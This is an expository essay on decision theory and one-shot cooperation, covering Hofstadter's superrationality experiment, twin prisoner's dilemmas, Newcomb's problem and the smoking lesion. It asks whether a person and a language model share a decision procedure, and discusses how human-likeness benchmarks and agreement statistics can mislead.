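# Imitating human outputs versus sharing the human decision procedure

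## What does cooperation without communication require of two agents?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and desires. Game theory extends this to several agents, where the result for each depends on what the others do. Most accounts of cooperation rely on promises, threats or the expectation of meeting again. A smaller literature, which began in philosophy and was later taken up by artificial intelligence researchers, considers agents who cannot communicate, will never meet again, and cannot affect what the other does. Under some theories of rational choice, each should still cooperate if their choices are linked in the right way. There is still dispute about what kind of link is enough and which agents could share one.

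The standard test case is the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version in Hofstadter's *Metamagical Themas* (1985), two strangers each send in one word. If both write "cooperate", each gets $3, and if both write "defect", each gets $1. If they differ, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator nothing. Defecting brings $5 instead of $3 if the other player cooperates, and $1 instead of nothing if the other defects, so it "dominates", meaning that it pays more against either move. Two players who both act on this get $1 each when they could have had $3.

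Repetition makes the dilemma less severe, because players who meet again can reward and punish each other. Hofstadter wanted a single round, in which nobody can learn anything about how the others tend to play.

### Hofstadter's letter to twenty friends

In June 1983, Douglas Hofstadter reported the results of a Prisoner's Dilemma he had run with twenty friends, using prize money from Scientific American. He wrote to each friend asking for a single letter, C to cooperate or D to defect, to be played against each of the other nineteen. If everyone cooperated, each would get $57; if everyone defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95 and leave the others with $54 each. He forbade them to consult one another and told them to care only about maximizing their own winnings, not about the group's total or who came out ahead.

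He expected a majority to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so that each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15.

Hofstadter's twenty players were all his acquaintances, which makes them a poor sample, and he later wished his letter had put more stress on how rational they all were. Their reasons are more informative than the number who cooperated or defected. Several defectors stated the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel lost a night's sleep wanting to cooperate, but could not justify it, since nothing he did would affect what anybody else did. The cooperators had not found the argument Hofstadter hoped for either. Charles Brenner did not want an international journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan flipped a coin.

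Hofstadter was hoping for the following argument. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who each divide 507 by 13 will both get 39 without communicating, because arithmetic is the same in both places. If reasoning alone determines what to do in the dilemma, it must likewise lead every rational player to the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are all C or all D. Each player gets $57 if all choose C and $19 if all choose D, so rational players will choose C. Hofstadter called players "superrational" if they rely on one another's rationality and expect the others to do the same. Superrational cooperation is cooperating in a one-off dilemma because the other player, reasoning as you do, will make the same choice.

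He explicitly denied that anything magical happens. Suppose the other players' answers are already sealed in envelopes on the desk. If a player changes her mind from D to C, those answers stay the same, but her guess about them changes, just as a pupil who finds a mistake in her own long division changes her guess about what the other pupils wrote.

Hofstadter's argument is weakest in its premise that reasoning dictates one answer. Bright people who thought hard about the letter split 14 to 6, and the mathematical puzzle writer Martin Gardner complained of an endless regress of guesses about guesses. A player has to deal with her actual opponents, even if Hofstadter could answer that his friends had reasoned badly.

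Scott Buresh, one of the twenty who replied, assumed that the others were going through the same mental process as he was. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, inferred that six or seven of the twenty would cooperate, worked out that defecting would earn him about three times as much, and defected. His forecast was almost exactly right. But using his own mind as a model of the others gave him no reason to cooperate, because he never asked whether his forecast should change with his own decision.

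### The twin dilemma and three ways to reason about it

Philosophers sharpen the case by making the likeness perfect. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, writing from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, describe an agent who plays against her psychological twin. The two know that they reason in the same way from the same considerations. They sit in separate rooms and cannot communicate, and neither decision has any causal effect on the other. The agent's winnings are these, and the twin's mirror them:

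| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Agent defects** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Three theories of choice give different accounts of this case. All three rank an act by its expected utility, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability that it comes about if the agent performs the act. They disagree about what "if" means here. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an agent who may pick up either a $1 bill or a $100 bill. Anyone who learns that she took the $1 bill will suspect she had a good reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who pays $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she were to take the $1 bill as things actually stand, she would just end up with less money. The expected utility of taking the $1 bill therefore depends on whether "if" means learning that she took it or intervening to make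 her take it.

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act whose causal effects are best. An agent who follows it knows she cannot affect her twin's choice, so she treats the probability that her twin cooperates, *p*, as the same for both of her acts. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and defecting is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. She therefore defects, her twin does the same, and each leaves with $1,000.

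Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that she would be most glad to learn she had chosen. The probability she assigns to her twin cooperating therefore depends on her own act. If she cooperates, her twin almost certainly does too, so she expects about $1,000,000. If she defects, she expects about $1,000. She therefore cooperates, without assuming that her choice causes her twin's.

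Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares propose, an agent's decision is the output of a function that maps her beliefs and goals to an action. She chooses the output that would be best, given everything that depends on that function. The twins are like two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both working out 6288 + 1048. The agent asks how the reasoning she shares with her twin should conclude. If it leads to cooperation, both get $1,000,000, and if it leads to defection, both get $1,000, so she cooperates.

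EDT and FDT thus agree about twins, but for different reasons. An EDT agent needs only for her act to be evidence about the other's act. An FDT agent needs the other's behaviour to depend on the function she computes, a relation that Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. She ignores correlations that lack it, such as the one between smoking and cancer when a single lesion causes both cancer and a taste for smoking. Because a function has only one output for a given input, she must also reason about what would follow if her function gave a different output, even though that is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory account of such reasoning, and they call this FDT's main drawback relative to CDT.

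Defenders of CDT do not accept that the extra money settles the matter. Their reply is best known from Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares note that David Lewis showed in 1979 that this problem has the same structure as the twin dilemma. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a visible $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box only if she foresaw that the agent would take it alone, so people who do so tend to end up rich. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay, considers a variant in which both boxes are transparent, so an agent who takes both is guaranteed $1,000 more than by taking one. The essay defends taking both as the rational choice, even though those who do so mostly leave with $1,000 and the others with a million. On this view the predictor rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she responds only to what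 agents do, and that any agent can get the million by predictably taking one box.

The main question is whether to judge a choice by what it adds to the situation the agent is already in, or by how well agents who make that choice do. The second standard seems more natural for the twin dilemma. Cooperators do well there because their twins cooperated for the same reasons they did, not because anyone rewards a way of thinking.

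Game theorists also object that the puzzle is badly posed. In an exchange that MIRI published, an anonymous correspondent suggested to Soares that ordinary game theory would get these problems right if someone specified them in enough detail. Soares disagreed about the prisoner's dilemma. Game theorists usually assume that the players have common knowledge of their rationality, which he argued amounts to common knowledge that everyone follows CDT. If the players instead know that all of them follow FDT, they cooperate in a single round.

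### How strong the link must be

Perfect twins are rare, so it matters how much likeness the argument needs. Let *c* be the probability that the other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and *d* the probability that it cooperates if she defects. With the payoffs of Yudkowsky and Soares, who let dollars stand for utility so that attitudes to risk drop out, an evidential reasoner computes:

- cooperating: 1,000,000 × *c*
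- defecting: 1,001,000 × *d* + 1,000 × (1 − *d*), which comes to 1,000 + 1,000,000 × *d*

Cooperation has the higher expected payoff when 1,000,000 × (*c* − *d*) is greater than 1,000, that is, when *c* − *d* is greater than 0.001. The conditional difference, *c* − *d*, is the probability that the other agent cooperates if I cooperate, minus the probability that it cooperates if I defect. If the other agent matches cooperation as often as it matches defection, a matching rate of *m* gives a difference of 2*m* − 1, so cooperation has the higher expected payoff when *m* is above 50.05%.

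The agent's choice should depend on this difference, not on how cooperative the other agent is. If an opponent cooperates 90% of the time whatever she does, cooperating is worth $900,000 and defecting $901,000, so she should defect. If an opponent cooperates 2% of the time when she cooperates and 1% when she defects, cooperating is worth $20,000 and defecting $11,000, so she should cooperate even though this opponent nearly always defects.

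That bar is very low because a million dollars depends on the other's move and only a thousand on one's own. Hofstadter's payoffs set a much higher bar. The conditional difference must exceed (1 + *d*)/3, which for a symmetric link means matching more than 71% of the time. This bar also rises somewhat as the other player grows more cooperative, because defecting gains $2 against a cooperator and only $1 against a defector. A difference of zero is too small in every prisoner's dilemma.

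People now test language models on the same puzzle, since a model is easy to copy. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas*, a 2026 research note, describes games between copies of Kimi K2.6, a Moonshot AI model. In effect, a player who cooperates gives up one point so that its copy gets two. An evidential reasoner therefore cooperates only if the copy's probability of cooperating is more than 0.5 higher given its own cooperation than given its own defection. The copies have the same parameters and prompt, but each samples its own answer, so they have the same probability of cooperating but may still choose differently.

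This makes the evidence subtler than it is between calculators. A copy that knew the shared probability exactly would learn nothing about the other's move from its own, so an evidential reasoner in that position would defect. If the copy is uncertain about the probability, its own move becomes evidence again. Suppose it thinks it equally likely that the two of them cooperate 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Its own cooperation is then a sign that the high figure is right. The chance that the other cooperates is 82% if it cooperates and 18% if it defects, and this difference of 0.64 is large enough for an evidential reasoner to cooperate. A functional reasoner does not need the uncertainty, because she treats the shared probability itself as her choice. Each copy's average score in this game equals that probability, so she sets it at one. Hofstadter did the same calculation for his own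 payoffs, where two players who both cooperate with probability *p* earn an average of 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars each, which is highest when *p* is one.

How a model reasons about its copies also depends on its training. The experimenters rewarded Kimi's answers according to how each scored against other answers from the same group. Under this scheme, a defector never does worse than the group's average. After this training, the model was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory when asked directly. The experimenters had simplified the set-up to make such an effect easy to observe, and they do not claim to know how large it would be in the training of commercial models.

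### From twins to people and models

When two agents are not copies of each other, the argument for cooperation has to rely on partial similarity. Evidential cooperation in large worlds extends this argument to distant agents, holding that anyone who accepts a theory such as EDT or FDT ought to compromise with the values of those who make decisions in a similar way. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* explains that what matters under EDT is whether your choice gives you evidence about the other agent's, while under FDT it is whether the two choices are logically connected. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) doubts that the idea should guide what humans or early AIs do. On his model of decision-making, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who do not.

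Language models are a concrete case of partial likeness. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and in post-training its developers shape it into an assistant or agent. The result often answers as a person would. This likeness matters to AI risk researchers, who disagree about whether advanced AIs would cooperate with one another but not with humans. Suppose a woman faces such a model in a single round of the dilemma. Like Buresh, she could consult her own inclinations and make a fair guess at its move. But she has Hofstadter's reason for cooperating only if the model is more likely to cooperate if she does than if she does not. Is her choice connected to the model's in that way?

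## Can two agents choose alike without their choices being linked?

Two agents can agree most of the time even when neither choice carries any information about the other. So we learn very little about whether a person and a model are linked by giving both the same dilemmas and counting how often they make the same choice.

### Agreement with no link at all

Take a woman who cooperates in 90% of one-off dilemmas and a model that also cooperates in 90% of them. Their choices are independent, so the model is as likely to cooperate when she defects as when she cooperates. Multiplying the two rates gives the frequency of each pair of moves:

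| | Model cooperates | Model defects |
|---|---|---|
| **She cooperates** | 81% | 9% |
| **She defects** | 9% | 1% |

Suppose a woman and a model each cooperate in 90 of 100 dilemmas. They make the same move in 82 of them, cooperating together in 81 and defecting together in 1. The model cooperates in 81 of the 90 dilemmas where she cooperates and in 9 of the 10 where she defects, which is 90% in both cases. Her choice therefore gives no evidence about the model's, so an evidential reasoner would defect.

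The model matches 90% of the woman's cooperative moves and 10% of her defections, so it cooperates 90% of the time whatever she does. Their choices match 82% of the time simply because both usually cooperate. The earlier rule for symmetric links would turn that 82% into a difference of 0.64, but it doesn't apply here because the model doesn't match both kinds of move at the same rate.

Researchers who compare AI systems run into the same problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that two independent models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will agree on at least 81% by chance. For two models at 50%, this minimum is 25%. A standard correction, called error consistency, subtracts the agreement expected from independent agents from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its maximum possible value.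 For the woman and the model, observed and expected agreement are both 0.82, so the corrected score is zero, as it should be.

### Easy dilemmas, hard dilemmas and the two pooled together

The correction is not enough when dilemmas differ from one another. Let half of them be easy to cooperate in, perhaps because the sacrifice is small, and half hard. The woman and the model each cooperate in 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, and within each kind their choices are still independent. In 200 dilemmas, 100 of each kind, the expected counts are:

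| | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 81 | 1 | 82 |
| **Only she cooperates** | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| **Only the model cooperates** | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| **Both defect** | 1 | 81 | 82 |

Someone who sees only the last column will find a strong link. The model cooperates in 82 of the 100 cases where she cooperates and in 18 of the 100 where she defects, so the apparent conditional difference is 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64.

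The link disappears within each kind of dilemma. In the easy ones, the model cooperates in 81 of the 90 cases where she cooperates and 9 of the 10 where she defects, or 90% either way. In the hard ones, it cooperates in 1 of the 10 cases where she cooperates and 9 of the 90 where she defects, or 10% either way. The pooled figure is high because most of the dilemmas where she cooperates are easy, and the model cooperates more in easy dilemmas.

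With the million-dollar payoffs of the twin dilemma, a woman who trusted the pooled figures would expect $820,000 from cooperating and $181,000 from defecting. Suppose she therefore always cooperates, but the model's choices don't change with her policy. The model still cooperates in half of the dilemmas overall, so she averages $500,000, when she would have averaged $501,000 by always defecting.

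An agent who knows which kind of dilemma she is in should use the figure for that kind. If she is unsure, her choice and the model's are partly linked again. If she is 95% confident that the dilemma is easy, then in 100 such cases both would cooperate in 77, she alone in 9, the model alone in 9, and neither in 5. The model's chance of cooperating is then 77/86 if she cooperates and 9/14 if she defects, a difference of about 0.25. That is far more than the 0.001 needed with the million-dollar payoffs, but less than is needed with Hofstadter's. With a million dollars at stake, an evidential reasoner would have to be about 99.99% sure that the dilemma was easy before the link became too weak to affect her choice.

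*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) sets out a well-known reply to this in detail. A person in Newcomb's problem might feel a tickle in her little finger exactly when the million is in the box. Once she has noticed the tickle, or its absence, her choice gives her no further evidence about the box, because the tickle "screens off" the box from the act. In the same way, the woman may notice that she is inclined to cooperate. That inclination is already her evidence that the dilemma is easy, and acting on it adds none. Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that careful deliberators always have such a signal in their own beliefs and desires. James Joyce's related requirement, that a fully rational choice uses all the information available, also favours the figure for the particular case over the pooled one.

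Philosophers dispute how widely this reply applies. Huttegger notes that Eells and Jeffrey left it unclear how deliberation produces the beliefs and desires that serve as the signal, and that Brian Skyrms showed their account does not reliably bring the evidential and causal theories together. Huttegger's own models bring them closer, with conflict remaining only where an agent expects not to be fully effective in carrying out her choices. The reply also has a drawback, since an evidential reasoner with a tickle takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and, by the same argument, defects even against her twin. A woman who can see whether her dilemma is easy or hard does not need this reply.

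Functional reasoners have a further reason not to rely on frequencies. For them, a within-situation difference of zero does not rule out a link, as with the copies of Kimi that sampled their answers separately. Two working calculators always give the same answer to a given sum, so holding the sum fixed leaves no variation to compare, even though both answers depend on the same function. To know whether two agents' choices are linked, one has to know why they agree.

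### Where agreement comes from

Two agents can come to make the same choice in at least five ways, which differ in what one agent would have chosen if the other had chosen differently.

- Chance. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that both happen to be pink. If the owner of the one in Paris had bought a green one, the one in Tokyo would still be pink. Two players who each flip a coin and both get "cooperate" are in the same position.

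- The same obvious incentives. Offered a choice between a $1 bill and a $100 bill, nearly everyone takes the $100. If one person took the $1 on a whim, everyone else would still take the $100. So many ways of thinking lead to this answer that sharing the answer is hardly any evidence of sharing the thinking. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players can both defect for no better reason than that each saw the larger number.

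- A shared cause. A woman may have grown up on the same stories and arguments that later went into a model's training text, and both may lean towards cooperation as a result. If she had overcome her upbringing and defected, the text would have been the same and so would the model's choice. Her choice can still be news about the model if she does not know how strongly that text pushes its readers towards cooperation.

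- Copying or predicting. In another example from Yudkowsky and Soares, a scribe watches the calculator in Paris and writes down what it shows. If it had shown a different number, she would have written a different number. The dependence runs only one way, since a slip of her pen changes nothing on the display. It also reaches only as far as the copier's information. A forecast based on what people of the woman's age and education usually do would be the same if she in particular chose differently.

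- Computing the same function. Two working calculators that add the same numbers need no common design or history: people and aliens could have discovered arithmetic separately. If the sum came to something else, both displays would change. But if a cosmic ray corrupted one of them, the other would still show 7336.

When two agents share a function, "if she had chosen differently" can mean two things. A cosmic ray might make the woman press the wrong button after she has reasoned her way to cooperation, in which case the other agent's choice stays the same. Both choices would change only if the reasoning they share led to a different conclusion.

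These explanations can overlap. If two pupils learned long division from the same textbook, their answers have a common cause, and they also compute the same function because they learned the same method. If they had instead memorised a list of answers from the book, they would still agree on every problem in the list. In both cases, one pupil's slip would not change the other's answer, but only the pupils who learned the method would also agree on problems that weren't in the book.

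### What a human-likeness score measures

Benchmarks of "human-likeness" usually measure how often, or how closely, a model's answers match people's across many questions. A model can score well on plain accuracy without any information about the person it is matched with. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested "digital twins", language models given a real person's earlier answers so that they can answer new questions as that person would. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model without personal information and 0.629 for random answers. A model can also reach a low average error by staying near the middle of the scale. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues, 2026) therefore looked separately at people with very high or very low scores on a personality questionnaire, and found that models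 often gave central values even for them.

Correcting for chance removes the agreement that two high rates produce by themselves, but not the effect of pooling. Across the 200 easy and hard dilemmas, the woman and the model each cooperate half the time, so independent agents would agree in 50% of cases. They actually agree in 82%, which gives an error consistency of (0.82 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.64. This value falls to zero when the easy and hard dilemmas are analyzed separately.

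In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) show that this score, error consistency, is a rescaled covariance between whether the model gets an image right and what share of people get it right. A model therefore scores highly if it fails on the images that people find difficult. In one of their tests, models and people identify objects from black silhouettes. The ten human observers had an average score of 0.489 with one another, though presumably no observer's mistake could have changed another's answer. The test also could not have detected a link within a single image, because the models' answers were fixed for each image. Athreya and Malladi note that agreement does not imply human-like mechanisms.

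Correlations can mislead in the same way. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built simulations of 1,052 people from long interviews and reported a correlation of 0.66 between simulated and real behaviour in five economic games, one of them a prisoner's dilemma. Peng and colleagues found an average of only about 0.20 for their twins. They point out that the earlier team correlated answers across questions for each person, while their own study correlated answers across people for each question. A simulation can do well on the first measure by giving generally popular answers, but doing well on the second requires predicting who will differ from whom.

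Even the stricter measure does not fully remove the effect of pooling. The model with no personal information should have had no correlation with individual people, but its correlation was 0.08. Peng and colleagues attribute this to participants sometimes seeing different versions of a question. The model saw the same version as the person it was matched with, and both responded to it. This is a small example, in real data, of the same effect as in the easy and hard dilemmas.

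A benchmark relevant to cooperation would have to keep the dilemma and its wording fixed and measure how much more often the model cooperates with people who cooperate than with people who defect. Correlation across people within one question is close to this measure. If a twin and its person each cooperated half the time, a correlation of 0.20 would mean that the twin cooperated 20 percentage points more often when its person cooperated than when its person defected. But those twins had the person's answers to more than 500 questions, and a model facing a stranger has no such data. If the model knows nothing about the stranger beyond the dilemma itself, its answers cannot vary with the stranger's once the dilemma is fixed and the model's rate of cooperation is known, so the measured difference will be zero.

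That would settle the matter for an evidential reasoner who knew the model's record. A functional reasoner would still want to know whether she and the model reach their answers by the same procedure. Experimenters cannot make a person's decision function return a different output, but they can change the dilemma so that the possible explanations predict different choices. They can remove the obvious incentive, pose dilemmas unlike any that people have written about, or change a detail that matters to one line of reasoning but not to another. If the woman's choice and the model's changed together across many such cases, chance and obvious incentives would become poor explanations, and a shared procedure a better one.

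## Is a common cause enough, or must the two compute the same thing?

A woman and a language model may agree about a dilemma because the same stories shaped both of them, or because both use the same procedure to work through it. Under evidential decision theory, the shared stories can be enough for her to treat her choice as evidence of the model's. Under functional decision theory, the stories matter only if they led both to compute the same function. Philosophers debate this using two problems that have the same payoffs but different sources of correlation.

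### A predictor and a lesion

In Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969, an agent takes either a closed box alone or the closed box and a visible $1,000. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone, and otherwise left it empty. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, 99% of the predictor's past predictions were correct. An evidential reasoner therefore expects $990,000 (0.99 × $1,000,000) from the closed box alone. She expects only $11,000 from taking both, which is the sure $1,000 plus $10,000 for the 1% chance that the predictor was wrong, so she takes the closed box alone. A causal reasoner takes both, because the visible $1,000 is extra whether the closed box is full or empty.

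The smoking lesion comes from Brian Skyrms (1980). In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking, and it also gives 99% of those who have it a fatal lung cancer. People without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. An agent cannot tell whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her and escaping cancer is worth $1,000,000. One table of payoffs fits both problems:

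| | Box full, or no cancer | Box empty, or cancer |
|---|---|---|
| **Take one box, or refrain** | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| **Take both boxes, or smoke** | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent has a 99% chance of escaping cancer if she doesn't have the lesion and a 1% chance if she does. An agent who reasons evidentially from the correlation alone will refrain from smoking if lighting a cigarette would raise her probability of having the lesion by more than about 0.001. If everyone with the lesion smoked and nobody else did, her expected payoffs would be the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking. But most people think she should smoke, because refraining does nothing to protect her.

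Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent must treat the two problems alike, either taking both boxes and smoking or taking one box and not smoking. Yudkowsky and Soares want to take one box and smoke, which on average earns the most in each problem. To show that the problems differ, they imagine offering a causal reasoner two binding contracts, one that commits her to taking one box before the predictor makes a prediction, and one that commits her to not smoking before the cancer spreads. She signs the first because it causes the predictor to fill the box. She refuses the second because it would deprive her of a pleasure without changing her risk of cancer.

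This argument shows that the problems differ, but not that the difference still matters when the agent chooses. The first contract works because she signs it before the prediction. Once the box is closed, a causal reasoner can say that she can no longer influence its contents, and that the box is now like the lesion.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor's method still matters. A reliable predictor must have built some accurate model of the agent, so the agent in effect has a twin inside the predictor's mind. A lesion contains no model of how the agent will decide. An FDT agent therefore imagines the prediction changing with her choice, but holds her risk of cancer fixed. Smoking is then worth $1,000 more to her than refraining, whatever that risk is.

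### Depending on a function

Yudkowsky and Soares hold that two physical systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on that function. They argue that this is not just a common cause under another name. Any two calculators on Earth owe their existence to many of the same historical events, but calculators built separately by people and aliens on different sides of the universe would also agree. They leave open whether a law of nature, a universal or a mathematical structure explains this agreement, but they don't think the explanation has to be a cause.

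So a shared history is neither necessary nor sufficient. The pink calculators in Paris and Tokyo match by coincidence. Suppose instead that one factory had painted both. The colour of one would then be excellent evidence about the colour of the other, but repainting the Paris calculator green would still leave the Tokyo one pink. A functional reasoner therefore treats the factory's paint like the lesion, as a common cause that correlates two things without making either depend on the other.

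The scribe who writes down what the Paris calculator shows is a different case, because her note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively. Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. An FDT agent therefore considers the effects of its choice, as a causal reasoner does, and also whatever else depends on its decision function.

In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) allow that a system's output can depend on an agent's decision procedure even if the system doesn't run that procedure. In their story, Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. He decided yesterday whether to wait in Damascus or in Aleppo, and he always predicts correctly. He may know nothing about how she thinks and may simply look her up in an appointment book. If she believes the book is reliable, then on their account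 what it lists depends on her decision procedure, so if it lists Damascus, that is because her procedure's output is to stay.

They also describe a predictor who knows that 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, and who looks only at the agent's eyes. A blue-eyed FDT agent sees that this prediction doesn't depend on her decision procedure, so she takes both boxes. Both predictors can be very accurate, but if her procedure had led to a different choice, the entry in the book would have been different, while her eyes would still have been blue.

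Levinstein and Soares also consider a brain lesion that steadies people's nerve and makes their hands shake. They conclude that the lesion cannot change what a fixed function yields for a given input, just as a blow to a calculator cannot change the sum of 6288 and 1048. It can only change which procedure a person follows, or override that procedure. Likewise, the stories a woman grew up with may determine which procedure she ends up with, but not what that procedure yields in a particular dilemma. So to a functional reasoner, a common cause matters only because it may have led two agents to share a procedure.

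### Supposing that a fixed function came out differently

All this requires the agent to suppose that her function gives a different output, an impossible supposition that Yudkowsky and Soares concede they cannot yet explain. *On Functional Decision Theory* explains why this is a serious problem. Mathematicians reason from impossible suppositions to derive contradictions, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If an FDT agent reasoned this way, she would conclude both that the closed box would be empty if she took both boxes and that it would be full. Her probabilities would also be a problem, because an agent who is certain of basic arithmetic is committed to the function's actual output and cannot coherently suppose another. It is also unclear what she should hold fixed, such as whether her function would still give the same answers in every other dilemma if it gave a different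 answer in this one.

Yudkowsky and Soares regard the difficulty as technical. Mathematicians think sensibly about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. Yudkowsky and Soares also tried to avoid the problem by having the agent ask what would happen if she used a different function. But the predictor used her original function to predict her, so she would have to imagine the predictor responding as though that function behaved like the new one, which is the same impossible supposition.

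*On Functional Decision Theory* suggests a milder supposition, that I am the kind of agent who cooperates here, which is an ordinary possibility. This works against a twin if we also suppose that she is the same kind of agent, but whether a stranger is the same kind of agent is the point in dispute.

*FDT fails to get the answer Y&S want in most instances* (Y&S are Yudkowsky and Soares), a reply to FDT's critics, points out that CDT also takes a problem's causal structure as given and doesn't say how an agent learns it. That is fair, but people have well-tried ways of finding out what causes what, and nobody has an equally good way of finding out what depends on a function. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, by an academic decision theorist sympathetic to FDT, grants that the theory may be under-defined but says that properly defined variants can achieve its aims.

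Levinstein and Soares admit that there is no full theory of similarity between functions. This does little harm with exact copies, because everyone agrees that their outputs would change together. It is a bigger problem for a person and a model, which are at best partly alike.

### Between the lesion and the predictor

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* questions whether predictors and lesions differ in kind. A predictor can do better than chance without modelling anyone. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, she only needs to know where the agent comes from. On the most natural reading of FDT, the agent treats this as a mere statistical correlation and takes both boxes. According to the critique, most ways of predicting people are like this, so FDT agents would take both boxes in most versions of Newcomb's problem, which was supposed to motivate the theory.

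The critique then describes a physical condition that makes some people tend to take one box and also causes money to be in the closed box. An FDT agent treats the condition like the lesion and takes both boxes. In a second case, someone inspects the condition and puts the money in if she sees that it will lead the agent to take one box. She is a predictor, so the FDT agent presumably takes one box, though the condition explains as much as it did before. Now suppose she understands less and less of what she is doing. At some point the FDT agent has to switch to taking both boxes, and it seems implausible that such a tiny change could decide what is rational.

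The reply to the critics accepts that FDT agents seem to take both boxes too often, but it finds some dependence even in the Scottish case. Suppose 10% of Scots read a certain fairy tale as children, and that this is part of why a particular Scottish agent chooses as she does. If her reasoning had led her to choose differently, the other readers of the tale might well have done so too. The prediction is based on what Scots do, so it depends a little on her reasoning, though perhaps not enough to change what the predictor puts in the box.

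If dependence comes in degrees like this, the agent's reasons can weaken gradually along the series. But working out the degrees requires a theory of similarity, which nobody has. The fairy tale is itself a common cause, and it counts here only because it affected how its readers reason. If it had only given them a nervous habit of reaching for one box, they would be in the same position as the smokers.

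*FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* argues that even a small difference in reasoning can break the functional link between two players. Suppose they want to follow the same ideal theory, but each has limited computing power and approximates it in her own way. The two approximations are different functions, although both derive from the ideal one. When a player imagines her own approximation giving a different output, the other player's output stays the same, so she reasons as a causal decision theorist would and defects.

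The post contrasts her with a player who uses ordinary conditional probability. That player treats her own output as evidence of what the ideal theory recommends, and so of what the other player will do. Suppose each follows the ideal recommendation 80% of the time, and she initially thinks it equally likely to be cooperation or defection. Then the other cooperates with probability 0.68 if she does and 0.32 if she doesn't. The difference, 0.36, is far more than the 0.001 needed to favor cooperation with the million-dollar payoffs.

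The post considers two ways to solve the first player's problem. The players might happen to use exactly the same approximation, but this is very unlikely because there are so many possible ones. Or each might reason as though she were choosing what the ideal theory recommends. The post leaves it unclear whether her choice would then really affect the other player's or whether she would only be pretending that it did. It concludes that the theory should use conditional probabilities, which is much closer to the evidential view.

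### The case for any correlation that survives

For an evidential reasoner, a correlation that remains after she has taken everything she knows into account is a reason to act, wherever it comes from. Two predictors might each be right 99% of the time about people in exactly her position, one by simulating them and the other by a method nobody understands. She takes one box from either predictor and expects $990,000. A functional reasoner has to find out how the second predictor works before she can decide, even though people who take one box can expect the same payoff from both.

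The smoking lesion is less damaging to this view than it looks. The FAQ *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* applies the tickle reply, with the agent's desire to smoke as the tickle. It quotes the philosopher Arif Ahmed's distinction between how often two things occur together in a population and how strongly an agent should expect one given the other, all things considered. Only the second matters for EDT. The drawback is again that the reply leads to taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

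Ahmed also describes a case in which a cause of the agent's choice gives her a reason to act on a correlation. Bob offers her two bets on whether the past state of the world was one that would cause her to take Bet 2. If it was, Bet 1 pays $10 and Bet 2 pays $1. If it wasn't, Bet 1 loses $1 and Bet 2 loses $10. Bet 1 is $9 better either way, so a causal reasoner takes it. But she can be confident that taking Bet 1 will lose her $1 and that taking Bet 2 will win her $1. The past state causes the choice, nobody predicted anything, and no further information could weaken the connection. A functional reasoner might also take Bet 2, if she thinks the truth of the proposition depends on her function. According to the FAQ, there is some dispute over whether this is a genuine decision problem.

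The FAQ also answers the objection that a single agent's influence over strangers must be too small to matter. A small influence could mean that she certainly shifts each stranger's behaviour slightly, and these effects add up over many strangers. It could also mean that she has a small chance of shifting each stranger completely. For this second case, the FAQ borrows a comparison with a box of a million balls, in which each ball drawn has a one in a thousand chance of being blue. Someone who draws one ball will probably not see a blue one, but she can be almost sure that the box contains many. This reply depends on there being many strangers whose choices are partly independent, so it does little to answer the objection for a woman who faces one model once.

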